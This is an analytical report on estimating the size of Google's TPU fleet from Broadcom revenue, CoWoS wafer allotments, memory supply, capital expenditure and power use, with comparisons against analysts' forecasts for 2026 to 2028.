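Epoch AI's written method assumes fairly constant v5p production through fiscal 2025, but its table shows production falling from 96,000 chips in the first quarter of 2025 to 32,000 in the second and none after that. If production had stayed at the first quarter's rate, about $1.2 billion of the spending would move from the v6e to the v5p, and the ten-month total would be 4% lower.

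These totals differ slightly from the size of Google's fleet, even for a period when Google bought every TPU. The data start at the end of October 2022, so they omit older chips that may still be running. They also don't subtract chips that Google has retired, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. This has little effect on total computing power because the early chips were weak. Chips from before 2024 make up a fifth of the 5.7 million TPUs counted up to November 2025, but only about 7% of the total computing power.

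### What the 90% interval covers

Spending, production cost, margin and mix are all ranges, and Epoch AI combines them using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats the process many times (10,000 in Epoch AI's dataset on chip components). The middle result is the central estimate, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results.

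Simulation gives a narrower price range than combining the extremes. For Ironwood, the lowest production cost and lowest margin give a price of $9,200, and the highest of each give $15,700. The published range is $9,800 to $14,700 because the simulation rarely draws two extreme values together.

Relative to the estimates, the intervals are widest for chips whose production was starting or ending. In the third quarter of 2025, when the v6e was in full production, Epoch AI estimated 729,000 chips, with an interval of 563,000 to 921,000, or roughly 25% either way. For Ironwood, whose production was just starting, it estimated 51,000, with an interval of 24,000 to 78,000, or more than 50% either way.

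For 2024, the lower ends of these intervals add up to 1.4 million chips and the upper ends to 3.1 million. The 90% interval for the whole year is narrower than that range, because a high count for one generation often means a low count for another, and some errors cancel out between quarters. An error in Broadcom's margin would not cancel out, because it would push every quarter's count in the same direction.

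The interval reflects only the uncertainty included in the simulation. The true count could lie well outside it if the experts who advised Epoch AI were all wrong about when a line switched, or if Google's contract prices differ from the second-hand figures behind the cost model.

Epoch AI's overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips is a reason for caution here. Epoch AI wrote that it was "relatively confident" of a total above 2 million, but Amazon later announced 1.4 million. The TPU estimate has a firmer basis because it starts from reported revenue, while the Trainium2 estimate relied on indirect evidence from data centers.

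Nvidia provides a fairer test, because Epoch AI also divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated chip prices. This gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips up to October 2025, excluding Hopper versions made for China. Huang's figures were 4 million and 3 million. The estimated total was only 2% too low, but the Hopper count was about 8% too high and the Blackwell count 15% too low. The Hopper result is also not fully independent, because Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly in January 2026 after finding that its corrected model gave more Hopper chips than Nvidia had disclosed.

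Dividing revenue by price can thus give a good estimate of the total number of chips but assign too many to one generation and too few to another. This misallocation is probably larger for TPUs than for Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia's executives comment in detail on which generations they are selling and Google's do not.

### The January 2026 revision

In the same month, after feedback from experts, Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates, which depend heavily on the assumed mix of chip generations. The new version moved v5e production earlier and ended it by the close of 2024, gave the v5p a larger share of 2024 production, and had the v6e dominant by the first quarter of 2025. Epoch AI also lowered its range for Broadcom's margin, from 65–75% to 55–70% for fiscal 2023 and from 50–70% to 50–65% for later years.

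The number of chips rose by 5% and their total cost by 3%, but their estimated computing power rose by 36%, because newer TPUs provide far more computing power per dollar. At the median prices, $1 billion buys about 370,000 v5e chips or 244,000 v6e chips. The v6e has almost five times the peak 8-bit speed of the v5e, so the v6e chips provide about three times the total computing power even though there are a third fewer of them.

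The average price fell by about 2%, probably because the lower margins made every generation cheaper. On its own, a mix with more advanced chips should have raised the average price and lowered the number of chips. The two changes had opposite effects on the number of chips, so it barely changed, but both raised the estimate of computing power.

The revision was large compared with the uncertainty that Epoch AI reports. Its 90% interval for Google's TPUs at the end of 2025, 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, extends about 20% below the central estimate and 15% above it. If the earlier interval was about as wide, the new estimate fell outside it. The stable unit count is therefore a poor reason to trust the estimate of computing power, which could easily be off by more than the published interval suggests.

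### Ironwood and the next generation

The price of Ironwood had little effect on the counts up to 2025 but matters a great deal for 2026. In You's estimate, the number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026 while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip was about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter. In the illustration, the difference between a price of $8,000 and one of $12,000 changed the count by 8%, but the effect is larger when Ironwood makes up most of what Broadcom ships. If every chip were an Ironwood, the lower price would mean 50% more chips for the same revenue.

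Broadcom now also sells Ironwood to Anthropic, which may not pay the same price as Google. Epoch AI plans to use the average price paid by all TPU customers. The estimates will need a separate production cost and price for the 8i. As the 8i's share of shipments grows, they will again become less certain because of the change between generations.

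## Counting TPUs from packaging capacity

Analysts can also estimate TPU production without Broadcom's accounts, by starting from the factories that package the chips. In a CoWoS package, the dies and memory sit on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC makes many interposers side by side on a round wafer, known as a CoWoS wafer. (The processor dies come from separate logic wafers.) The number of CoWoS wafers set aside for TPUs gives the number of chips:

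chips = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Packaging yield is the share of packages that work after assembly. Customers receive the chips weeks after packaging begins, so the analyst also has to shift the result forward in time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* assumes a delay of about eight weeks, with a range of six to ten.

This method needs no prices or profit margins, and it can include the TPUs designed with MediaTek. Its main weakness is that the wafer allotments are secret.

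### Why package size matters

A chip with more dies and more memory needs a larger interposer, so fewer fit on a wafer. *AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Morgan Stanley analysts Chan, Yen and colleagues, assumes that a wafer holds 27 of Nvidia's H200 chips, 14 of the newer B300 and only 8 of the Rubin R200. The same number of wafers produces less than a third as many Rubins as H200s.

They assume 16 Ironwood chips per wafer. Each chip has two compute dies, which measure about 700 square millimeters each in their model, and eight memory stacks, which Epoch AI takes to be 11 millimeters on each side. Together these cover about 2,370 square millimeters. A wafer 300 millimeters across has nearly 30 times that area, but rectangles leave unusable space at its round edge, and the dies need some room between them.

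TPU output is growing much more slowly than wafer use because packages are getting larger. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs took 81,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, when Google bought roughly 2.7 million chips, most of them the smaller v6e. That is about 33 chips per wafer. For 2026, Morgan Stanley expects TPUs to take more than three times as many wafers (265,000) but yield only about 50% more chips (4.08 million), or about 15 per wafer.

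An error in the assumed package size leads directly to an error in the chip count. Morgan Stanley assumes 20 TPU 8t chips per wafer, although its die and memory figures imply that the 8t has almost the same silicon area as Ironwood. If only 16 fit, the 40,000 wafers it assigns to the 8t would yield 640,000 chips instead of 800,000.

### An example for Ironwood

Chan and colleagues allot 145,000 CoWoS wafers to Ironwood in 2026. At 16 packages per wafer, that makes 2.32 million chips, which is the number they publish. They do not deduct failed packages. Epoch AI estimates a yield of 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S, the variant used for TPUs, and the midpoint gives:

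145,000 × 16 × 0.97 = 2.25 million chips

This is the number of working chips from wafers that enter packaging during 2026. If TSMC packages them at a steady rate, about 350,000 enter in the last eight weeks of the year and reach customers in 2027. But some of the chips delivered in early 2026 entered packaging in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom sold 310,000 Ironwoods in the first quarter of 2026 and assigns two-thirds of the packaging to the previous quarter, which adds about 210,000. Deliveries in 2026 are therefore roughly 2.1 million, 9% below the published figure.

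The wafer allotment is the least certain of these inputs. Using either end of the yield range changes the estimate by 2%, and fitting 15 packages on a wafer instead of 16 lowers it by 6%. An error of 30,000 wafers in the allotment would change the estimate by about 21%.

### Where the allotments come from

Morgan Stanley attributes its wafer figures to "Asian supply chain checks". For these checks, analysts typically talk to companies that make or test chips or supply chipmaking equipment, and work out how much capacity each customer has booked. Outsiders cannot verify the results. The bank also discloses that it does business with companies it covers, which may affect its objectivity.

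The figures change often. In the May note, Chan and colleagues raised MediaTek's 2026 allotment from 30,000 wafers to 40,000, which by their conversion adds 200,000 TPUs. They left Broadcom's total at 290,000 wafers but moved 30,000 of them from Amkor, an American packaging company, to TSMC.

Customers can also give up capacity they have booked. Wccftech describes an earlier Morgan Stanley note saying that AMD and Broadcom released CoWoS-S capacity because of weak demand, which allowed Nvidia to have it converted to CoWoS-L, the variant for larger packages. An analyst's figure for bookings may therefore be out of date within months, even if it was correct at first.

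One check is to compare the allotments with TSMC's total capacity, which TSMC doesn't disclose either. Epoch AI uses a range of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, based on industry reports. Morgan Stanley expects 120,000, and *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) reports that TSMC has raised its target to 125,000.

These are monthly rates at the end of the year, so multiplying them by twelve overstates the year's output. If capacity grew steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to 120,000, TSMC could package 1.14 million wafers in 2026, not 1.44 million. Morgan Stanley assigns at least 1.11 million wafers to TSMC, which is just within its own capacity estimate. If capacity reached only 100,000 a month, TSMC could package 1.02 million wafers, fewer than Morgan Stanley assigns to it.

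### The reported split for 2026

In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported, without naming a source, that Nvidia had secured about 595,000 CoWoS wafers for the year, Broadcom about 150,000 and AMD about 105,000. The Nvidia figure comes from a July 2025 Morgan Stanley note, which SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) summarized. The Broadcom figure probably comes from the same note, which forecast total demand of 1 million wafers.

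The split was a ten-month-old forecast when Tom's Hardware repeated it, and newer ones had already superseded it. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, the Taiwanese technology publication DigiTimes put Nvidia's 2026 bookings at 800,000 to 850,000 wafers. By May 2026, Morgan Stanley had raised its forecast to 875,000 wafers for Nvidia, 290,000 for Broadcom and 1.48 million in total, which nearly doubled Broadcom's allotment but barely changed Nvidia's share.

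Even with the current figure, multiplying all of Broadcom's wafers by the number of TPUs per wafer overcounts TPUs, because the allotment also covers custom chips that Broadcom makes for other customers. Morgan Stanley assigns 145,000 of the wafers to Ironwood and 80,000 to the TPU 8i, leaving 65,000, or 22%, for other uses. Counting those 65,000 as Ironwood wafers would add another million TPUs.

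MediaTek's 40,000 wafers for the 8t have to be added separately. Treating Broadcom's allotment as Google's omits these wafers and includes some that are not for Google, and the two errors would cancel out only by chance.

### Epoch AI's components dataset

Epoch AI runs the calculation in reverse. It starts with the number of chips sold and estimates how much manufacturing capacity they required in 2024 and 2025:

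CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package usually ruins the dies and memory attached to it. Die yield, which is typically 50 to 85% in advanced processes, matters more for logic wafers.

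Epoch AI then assigns each component to the quarter in which the factories used it. It places two-thirds of the packaging and memory in the quarter before the chip's sale and one-third in the quarter of the sale. It places 77% of the logic wafers, which TSMC finishes about ten weeks before the sale, in the earlier quarter.

The last step compares this demand with separate estimates of supply. For CoWoS, Epoch AI draws a straight line between reported year-end capacities. It estimates logic wafers from TSMC's revenue for each process, and its 2025 estimates for 3-nanometer wafers are 4 to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. For HBM, it estimates total market revenue by dividing a memory maker's HBM revenue by its estimated market share, and checks the yearly totals against Micron's figures of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

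By this method, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, slightly less than the "over 90%" that Epoch AI gives elsewhere. The demand estimates fit within the supply estimates, but this is a weak test of the TPU count. The unassigned 13% is as large as Google's share, so Epoch AI could have missed half of all TPUs without the total exceeding TSMC's capacity. The test is stricter for the end of 2024 and start of 2025, when the four companies' share reached 98 to 99%, but even then an overestimate for Nvidia could hide an underestimate for Google.

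Outside estimates of Google's own wafers provide a better test, and most of them agree with Epoch AI's:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, TPUs only | 51,000 wafers | 81,000 wafers |
| Global Semi Research, Google | – | About 80,000 wafers |
| JPMorgan, all Broadcom chips | 70,000 wafers | 96,000 wafers |
| Morgan Stanley, all Broadcom chips | 68,000 wafers | 85,000 wafers |

The two banks' figures should be higher because they include chips for Broadcom's other customers. That probably explains the small gap between Epoch AI and Morgan Stanley in 2025, but not the whole gap in 2024. Google accounted for nearly 90% of Broadcom's XPU revenue that year, and 90% of 68,000 wafers is about 61,000, a fifth more than Epoch AI's estimate. Either Epoch AI counted too few TPUs in 2024, or it overestimated how many fit on a wafer.

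This dataset derives its chip numbers from Broadcom's revenue, so it is not a second count of TPUs and contains any errors Epoch AI made in estimating prices and the mix of generations. The independent evidence comes from the outside wafer estimates, but only to the extent that analysts obtained them from the supply chain rather than by working backward from Broadcom's sales. An error in packages per wafer could also hide an error in the number of chips. If Epoch AI's chip count and its number of packages per wafer were both 20% too high, its wafer estimate would still be correct.

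### Memory as a check

The HBM formula can also be reversed to estimate the number of TPUs, by dividing the memory that Google's suppliers buy by the memory in each TPU. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs used 8% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, close to the 9% that the research firm TrendForce estimated.

A count based on memory depends even more on knowing the mix of chips. In Chan and colleagues' model, an Ironwood has 192 gigabytes of HBM, an 8t has 216 and an 8i has 288, so the memory for 3 million Ironwoods would be enough for only 2 million 8i chips. Companies may also stockpile memory, which Epoch AI does not model for Google.

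Estimates based on packaging capacity also depend on memory supply, because reserved CoWoS wafers produce no chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS was the tighter constraint in early 2025 and HBM was tighter later in the year, with the four large chip designers taking 97% of the world's HBM supply in the fourth quarter. When memory or another component is scarcer than packaging, a CoWoS allotment gives only an upper limit on the number of chips made.

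### Forecasts for 2026 to 2028

Morgan Stanley's forecast of 4.08 million TPUs is one of several forecasts of TPU output. *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reports figures from the Chinese brokerage GF Securities. DigiTimes's research arm published its forecast in *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (DIGITIMES, 2026). *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (Tom's Hardware) describes a client note from Fubon about 2028.

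| Forecaster | Date | Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 7 May 2026 | 2026 | 4.08 million | TPUs from allotted wafers, before packaging losses |
| GF Securities | Reported 25 August 2026 | 2026 | 4.50 million | TPU shipments |
| DigiTimes | 19 October 2026 | 2026 | 3.4 million (implied) | Google accelerator shipments |
| GF Securities | Reported 25 August 2026 | 2027 | 8.84 million | TPU shipments |
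| DigiTimes | 19 October 2026 | 2027 | 8.01 million | Google accelerator shipments |
| Fubon | Reported 30 July 2026 | 2028 | 12–15 million | v9 TPUs that Google plans to have |
| Fubon | Reported 30 July 2026 | 2028 | 12.4 million | Nvidia data center GPUs |

DigiTimes forecasts 8.009 million chips in 2027, an increase of 134%. This implies 3.42 million in 2026, a figure the forecast's summary doesn't state. GF Securities' forecast for 2026 is 32% higher. The two forecasts differ by only 10% for 2027 because DigiTimes expects faster growth.

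Part of the spread for 2026 comes from the delay between packaging and delivery. Morgan Stanley's wafer estimate implies 3.28 million TPUs designed with Broadcom. Epoch AI's estimates for these TPUs total about 1.7 million for the first nine months of the year. Matching Morgan Stanley's figure would take another 1.6 million in the fourth quarter, twice Epoch AI's third-quarter estimate, which is about 800,000 according to You.

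The two sets of numbers are easier to reconcile if a quarter of the year's wafers enter packaging in the last eight weeks, which is plausible when output is growing this fast. Broadcom would then deliver about 2.7 million TPUs in 2026, after allowing for yield and for chips packaged in late 2025. It would need to ship a little under 1 million in the fourth quarter, in line with the growth it has forecast. Adding deliveries of the 8t brings the total closer to DigiTimes' 3.4 million than to GF Securities' 4.5 million.

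Counts of packages and counts of dies are also easily confused. Fubon expects the v9 to have four compute dies, so 12 to 15 million packages would contain 48 to 60 million dies. Nvidia has sometimes counted dies, so comparing its output with Google's means little unless both numbers refer to packages.

Counting servers instead of chips can change which company is ahead. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026), published on 30 November, forecasts that TPU servers will make up more than 40% of the 4.65 million AI servers shipped in 2027, overtaking Nvidia's. The October forecast had Nvidia ahead in accelerators, with 9.1 million to Google's 8.0 million. The forecasts are compatible if a TPU server holds about four chips and the average Nvidia server holds more.

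Fubon's figure for 2028 is what Google wants, and factories may not be able to supply it. Fubon's note says the target would be hard to reach with TSMC alone. If a wafer holds 8 of the v9, as Morgan Stanley assumes for Nvidia's two-die Rubin, 12 to 15 million chips would need roughly 1.5 to 1.9 million CoWoS wafers, more than the industry is expected to use in 2026. Morgan Stanley forecasts that capacity, including at companies other than TSMC, will reach 245,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, Google would need 51 to 64% of the world's supply, compared with 18% in 2026.

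All of these forecasts cover TPUs built for any customer, not only those that will join Google's fleet.

### Packaging by Intel

In June 2026, The Information reported that Google had ordered more than 3 million TPUs for 2028 from another supplier, Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028*. TechNews' *是晶圓代工，還是先進封裝？* (2026) found analysts divided over whether Intel would make the processor dies or only package them. JPMorgan said Intel would only package them, according to Sina's *曝Intel 300万颗谷歌TPU大单不是晶圆代工！* (2026). JPMorgan's reading fits better with the report that Google had spent months testing Intel's packaging before placing the order.

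Intel's packaging process is called embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB). CoWoS-S puts a single silicon interposer under all the dies, and the interposer can be only about 3.3 times as large as the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. Instead of an interposer, EMIB uses small silicon bridges embedded in the package's organic base, only where two dies need to connect. According to 龙's *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU将采用英特尔EMIB-T封装*, SemiAnalysis expects this to cost less and allow larger packages.

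SemiAnalysis said in July that Google's next TPU, code-named Humufish, would use EMIB-T, a newer version of Intel's EMIB packaging that also carries power vertically through the bridges. *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026) identifies Humufish as the ninth-generation TPU. By late August, *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* (Liu, 2026) described Google's adoption of EMIB as confirmed. Production is at an early stage. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) reported on 6 December that Intel had started its first batches of a roughly 120 by 120 millimeter EMIB-T package and had validated memory from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for it.

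TPUs packaged this way use no CoWoS wafers, so a count based on TSMC's packaging lines will miss them. If Google gets 12 to 15 million TPUs in 2028 and Intel packages 3 million of them, the count will be 20 to 25% too low, or more if Google gets fewer TPUs. TrendForce cites an estimate attributed to Morgan Stanley that Intel's order could make up about half of Google's 2028 production.

To include Intel's share, analysts will need to know how many complete packages Intel can assemble, because EMIB has no interposer and so can't be counted in packages per CoWoS wafer. They will also need a different yield figure. TrendForce cites a report of about 90% for EMIB, while Epoch AI assumes 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S. SemiAnalysis warned that EMIB-T would be harder to produce in volume than standard EMIB.

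Delays at Intel could further complicate the count. SemiAnalysis described CoWoS as Google's fallback, so Google might hold capacity at both Intel and TSMC for the same chips, and adding the two would count those chips twice. Switching would take time, though. According to Tom's Hardware, engineers have to design dies for a particular kind of packaging, and EMIB and CoWoS-L are incompatible.

These TPUs would still show up in memory purchases, because they need HBM whoever packages them. They would also be included in TSMC's logic wafer output if JPMorgan is right that Intel does not make the dies, but even a large change in TPU production would be hard to see in TSMC's total. The four big AI chip designers used only about 10% of the world's advanced logic capacity in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Apple alone used more 3-nanometer wafers than all four combined.

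## What Google's own statements reveal

Google's technical papers, Alphabet's financial results and executives' remarks put bounds on the size of the TPU fleet. Some statements set a minimum, because Google must have had at least as many chips as it used to train a model. Alphabet's capital expenditure (capex), its spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, sets a maximum. Statements about growth or shortages are harder to use, because they could be true of a fleet of almost any size.

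Even Google's research on its own fleet does not say how many chips it has. In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues study how efficiently Google uses the TPUs that do its internal work. They mention "thousands of accelerators", which is too vague to help estimate the fleet's size because it would also be true of a fleet of millions. They also chart how the mix of chip types changed over five years, but not the number of chips.

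### Minimums from pods and Gemini models

Google's account of how it trained Gemini 2.5 gives a minimum for the number of v5p chips it had. The training ran on multiple v5p pods of 8,960 chips each, in several data centers, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). "Multiple" means at least two, so Google had at least 17,920 v5p chips. Epoch AI's estimate is about 665,000, or 37 times as many.

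The pod sizes in product announcements are weaker evidence. According to TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*, a TPU 8t pod can have up to 9,600 chips, which is slightly more than the maximum for an Ironwood pod. Since the v4, Google has put each rack of 64 chips into service as soon as it was ready, so a published pod size doesn't prove that a complete pod exists. Google almost certainly has many complete pods, but it would need more than 600 full Ironwood-sized pods to hold the 5.7 million TPUs that Epoch AI counted up to November 2025.

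The larger numbers in Google's announcements refer to how many chips its systems could connect. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that its Virgo network lets customers link a million AI accelerators across several sites. *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips* (Lin, 2026) reports similar plans that Google presented in Taiwan. A company would be unlikely to design such a network if it expected to own only 100,000 chips, but the design does not show how many it has. Similarly, Anthropic's contract to use "up to" a million TPUs sets a maximum for the contract, so it does not show that Google's fleet is at least that large.

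An engineer quoted by Google Cloud said the company expected to build fewer than 10,000 of its early TPUs but ended up building over 100,000. That was about a decade ago, so the number is of little use for estimating today's fleet.

In September 2026, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said that Google's TPU business was "more than twice that of the next largest hyperscaler", meaning the next largest data center operator (Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud CEO*). He did not name a unit. If he meant chips, and the next largest was Amazon with its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, Google had at least 2.8 million TPUs, which would be a much higher minimum. But "business" more naturally refers to revenue, which depends on prices and on how much of the fleet Google rents out.

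### Growth and shortages

In November 2025, Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, told employees that Google had to double its serving capacity every six months, according to SemiWiki's *All-hands meeting coinciding with GA of Ironwood release*. Serving capacity is the amount of AI work Google can do for its users. That is a fourfold increase each year and about a thousandfold increase in five years. Vahdat wanted to do this at essentially the same cost and power, so most of the growth would have to come from better chips and more efficient software rather than more chips.

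Epoch AI's estimate that Google's computing power grew about 3.7-fold in 2025 refers to the peak speed of the chips Google owned. It does not confirm Vahdat's figure, which describes a need that Google can meet partly through software improvements.

Google also reports how many tokens its models process for developers and companies. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. In July 2026, Pichai put the figure at about 22 billion a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, an increase of 37.5%. The number of chips behind it is:

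chips = tokens per minute ÷ tokens per minute per chip

If each chip handled 20% more tokens than in the previous quarter, Google needed only 15% more chips for this work. If customers switched to larger models and each chip handled 10% fewer tokens, it needed 53% more. Efficiency did change that quarter. Pichai said that engineering and hardware improvements had cut the cost of a response in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, to its lowest since launch.

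The total number of tokens is also hard to convert into a number of chips. Google's models process 22 billion tokens a minute, or 367 million a second. That would take 367,000 chips if each handled 1,000 tokens a second, but only 37,000 if each handled 10,000. The true rate depends on the model, the chip and the share of tokens that are input, because chips process input much faster than they generate output. The 22 billion figure also leaves out Search, the Gemini app and training.

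Google's executives have often said that they need more computing power. Pichai told employees in November 2025 that Google's cloud results would have been much better with more computing power, and in July 2026 he said the company was still "supply constrained". These remarks don't show how large Google's fleet is, since demand can exceed supply at any size, and they don't specify what was in short supply. An analyst quoted by Epoch AI said that Google didn't have enough TPUs to fill its data centers, whereas Lin described power as the bottleneck by September 2026. If TPUs were the bottleneck, Google could use extra ones immediately, but if power was, it would have to store them.

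In July 2026, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said Google would use more third-party capacity while it built more of its own (Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*). Google's token count can therefore rise without its fleet growing, because some of the work may run on other companies' hardware.

### What capital expenditure allows

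Alphabet's capex was $52.5 billion in 2024, and by October 2025 the company expected to spend $91–93 billion in 2025, according to The Star's *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). It spent $91.4 billion (Rallies' *Alphabet Forecasts 97% CapEx Surge to $175–185B for AI Buildout, Shares Fall*). In July 2026, Alphabet raised its 2026 forecast from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, with about 60% going to servers (S&P Global, 2026). The rest goes mainly to data centers and networking equipment.

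Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026. To meet its forecast, it would have to spend $63 to 73 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with $51.4 billion in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's capex | $52.5 billion | $91.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
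| Servers, if 60% of capex | $31.5 billion | $55 billion | $117–123 billion |
| TPU chips bought through Broadcom | $7–7.5 billion | About $12 billion | At most $19–30 billion |
| Those chips as a share of capex | 13–14% | 13% | At most 9–15% |

The TPU figures are the earlier estimates from Broadcom's revenue, for its fiscal years.

Server spending alone sets a very loose upper limit on how many TPUs Google bought. If Google had spent its entire $55 billion of 2025 server spending on TPUs at the average price of $4,400, it would have bought 12.5 million chips, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for the fiscal year.

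The limit is tighter once it includes everything a TPU needs to run. Every four Ironwood chips share a host computer with its own processor and memory, so a full pod needs 2,304 hosts. Optical cables and switches connect the racks, with 48 optical switches linking 64 racks in the v4 design. Google also has to pay for storage and for buildings with enough power and cooling. For these reasons, Epoch AI thinks Google's total TPU-related capex in 2025 was probably several times the $12 to 13 billion it spent on the chips.

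If chips make up half the cost of a TPU server, $12 billion of chips would go into $24 billion of servers. If networks and buildings cost another $40 for every $60 of servers, as in Alphabet's overall split, they would add $16 billion. The total would be $40 billion, or 3.3 times the cost of the chips.

Google also bought roughly $18 billion of Nvidia hardware, based on Epoch AI's estimate that Google accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Adding networks and buildings in the same proportion brings that to $30 billion. TPUs and Nvidia hardware would together account for $70 billion of the 2025 capex, leaving $21 billion for everything else, including the ordinary servers behind Search and YouTube. The $12 billion estimate is therefore consistent with Google's 2025 capex.

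An estimate of $18 billion would barely fit, because TPUs would then account for $60 billion and leave almost nothing for ordinary servers. This limit depends heavily on the share of a server's cost assumed to go to chips, falling to about $15 billion at 40% and rising to $22 billion at 60%.

Google's capital expenditure rules out TPU spending far above $12 billion in 2025. Spending could still have been far below that, with ordinary servers or buildings for later years accounting for the difference. Capital expenditure also can't be used to detect an error in the price per chip, because that would change the estimated number of TPUs but not the amount Google spent.

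If Google's spending on TPUs grows as fast as its total capex, it will reach $26 to 27 billion in 2026, which is within the earlier estimate of $19 to 30 billion based on Broadcom's revenue.

The check is becoming less reliable because Google now sells complete TPU systems to customers. Hardware that a company buys for resale normally counts as inventory, not capex. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026. Rijo notes that Alphabet did not explain the increase, but TPU systems awaiting sale are a likely cause.

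### Old chips

Adding up Google's TPU purchases overstates its fleet if the company has scrapped some of the chips. Google executives said in 2025 that TPUs seven and eight years old were still running at full utilization. Chips of that age are the v2, from 2017, and the v3, from 2018.

Alphabet depreciates its servers over six years, so these chips had already been fully depreciated. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, also assumes a six-year life. Epoch AI's count starts in late 2022, so even if Google scrapped every TPU after six years, none of the chips in that count would be gone before late 2028.

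The executives' remark doesn't establish how many old chips remain or how much useful work they do. Wongpanich and colleagues explain that a busy chip isn't necessarily productive. A TPU assigned to a job may be waiting for other chips or for the system to save its progress.

Old chips such as the v3 add little to Google's total computing power. At 16-bit precision, an Ironwood has a peak speed of 2,307 trillion operations per second, 19 times that of a v3. If Google still had a million v3 chips, they would match about 53,000 Ironwoods. At the rate Broadcom shipped TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, it would ship that many in about six days.

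A shortage of power could lead Google to retire chips that still work. Figures from Jouppi and colleagues imply that an Ironwood pod can do about six times as many operations per watt as a v4 pod and 16 times as many as a v3 pod, partly because Ironwood can use faster 8-bit arithmetic. In a data center with no spare power, replacing old TPUs with Ironwoods would increase computing capacity while reducing the number of chips.

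### Power use and satellite images

Electricity use offers a way to count chips without knowing their prices:

chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

IT power is the electricity drawn by computing equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads. Schneider and colleagues measured the average power of five TPU types across Google's fleet. For three of them, the table shows the measured power of each machine, including its host computer, divided by its number of TPUs. The Ironwood figure is Epoch AI's estimate based on the chip's design power, so it may be high compared with the measured averages.

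| TPU | IT power per chip | Chips per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| v5e | 146 watts | 6.8 million |
| v6e | 272 watts | 3.7 million |
| v5p | 544 watts | 1.8 million |
| Ironwood | About 1,700 watts | 0.6 million |

Multiplying these figures by Epoch AI's chip counts gives about 1.5 gigawatts for all the TPUs Google had bought up to November 2025, if all of them were running. Finding 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs would not confirm the count, because the same power could run 10 million v5e chips or 900,000 Ironwoods. Power is a better guide to computing capacity than to chip numbers, because peak 16-bit speed per gigawatt differs by a factor of about four among these chips, while the number of chips per gigawatt differs by a factor of almost 12.

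The method works better for companies with simpler fleets. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed its number of Nvidia chips and its power capacity for 2023 and 2024. In 2024 it added 290 megawatts and 197,000 chips, almost all of a single generation, which gave Epoch AI a reliable figure of 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI could also estimate the holdings of the AI developer xAI from two large sites that contain nearly all its capacity. Google has many more sites, where TPUs share space with Nvidia chips and ordinary servers, and it doesn't report how much power its TPUs use.

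Satellite images can help estimate how much power a site can use, because they show the size of its buildings and much of its cooling and electrical equipment. SemiAnalysis uses such images to forecast data center capacity building by building for several AI developers, including Google DeepMind. But the images can't show which chips are inside a building or whether it is full. They may also miss TPUs that replace older servers in existing buildings. A full count would require knowing what equipment is in each building, which Google doesn't publish.

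### The Trainium2 correction

Epoch AI overestimated Amazon's Trainium2 chip count based on evidence about one data center project. In 2025, Amazon's cloud division opened Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in several US data centers. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* reports that the division expected Anthropic to be using more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis forecast that Amazon's largest campus alone would hold just under a million.

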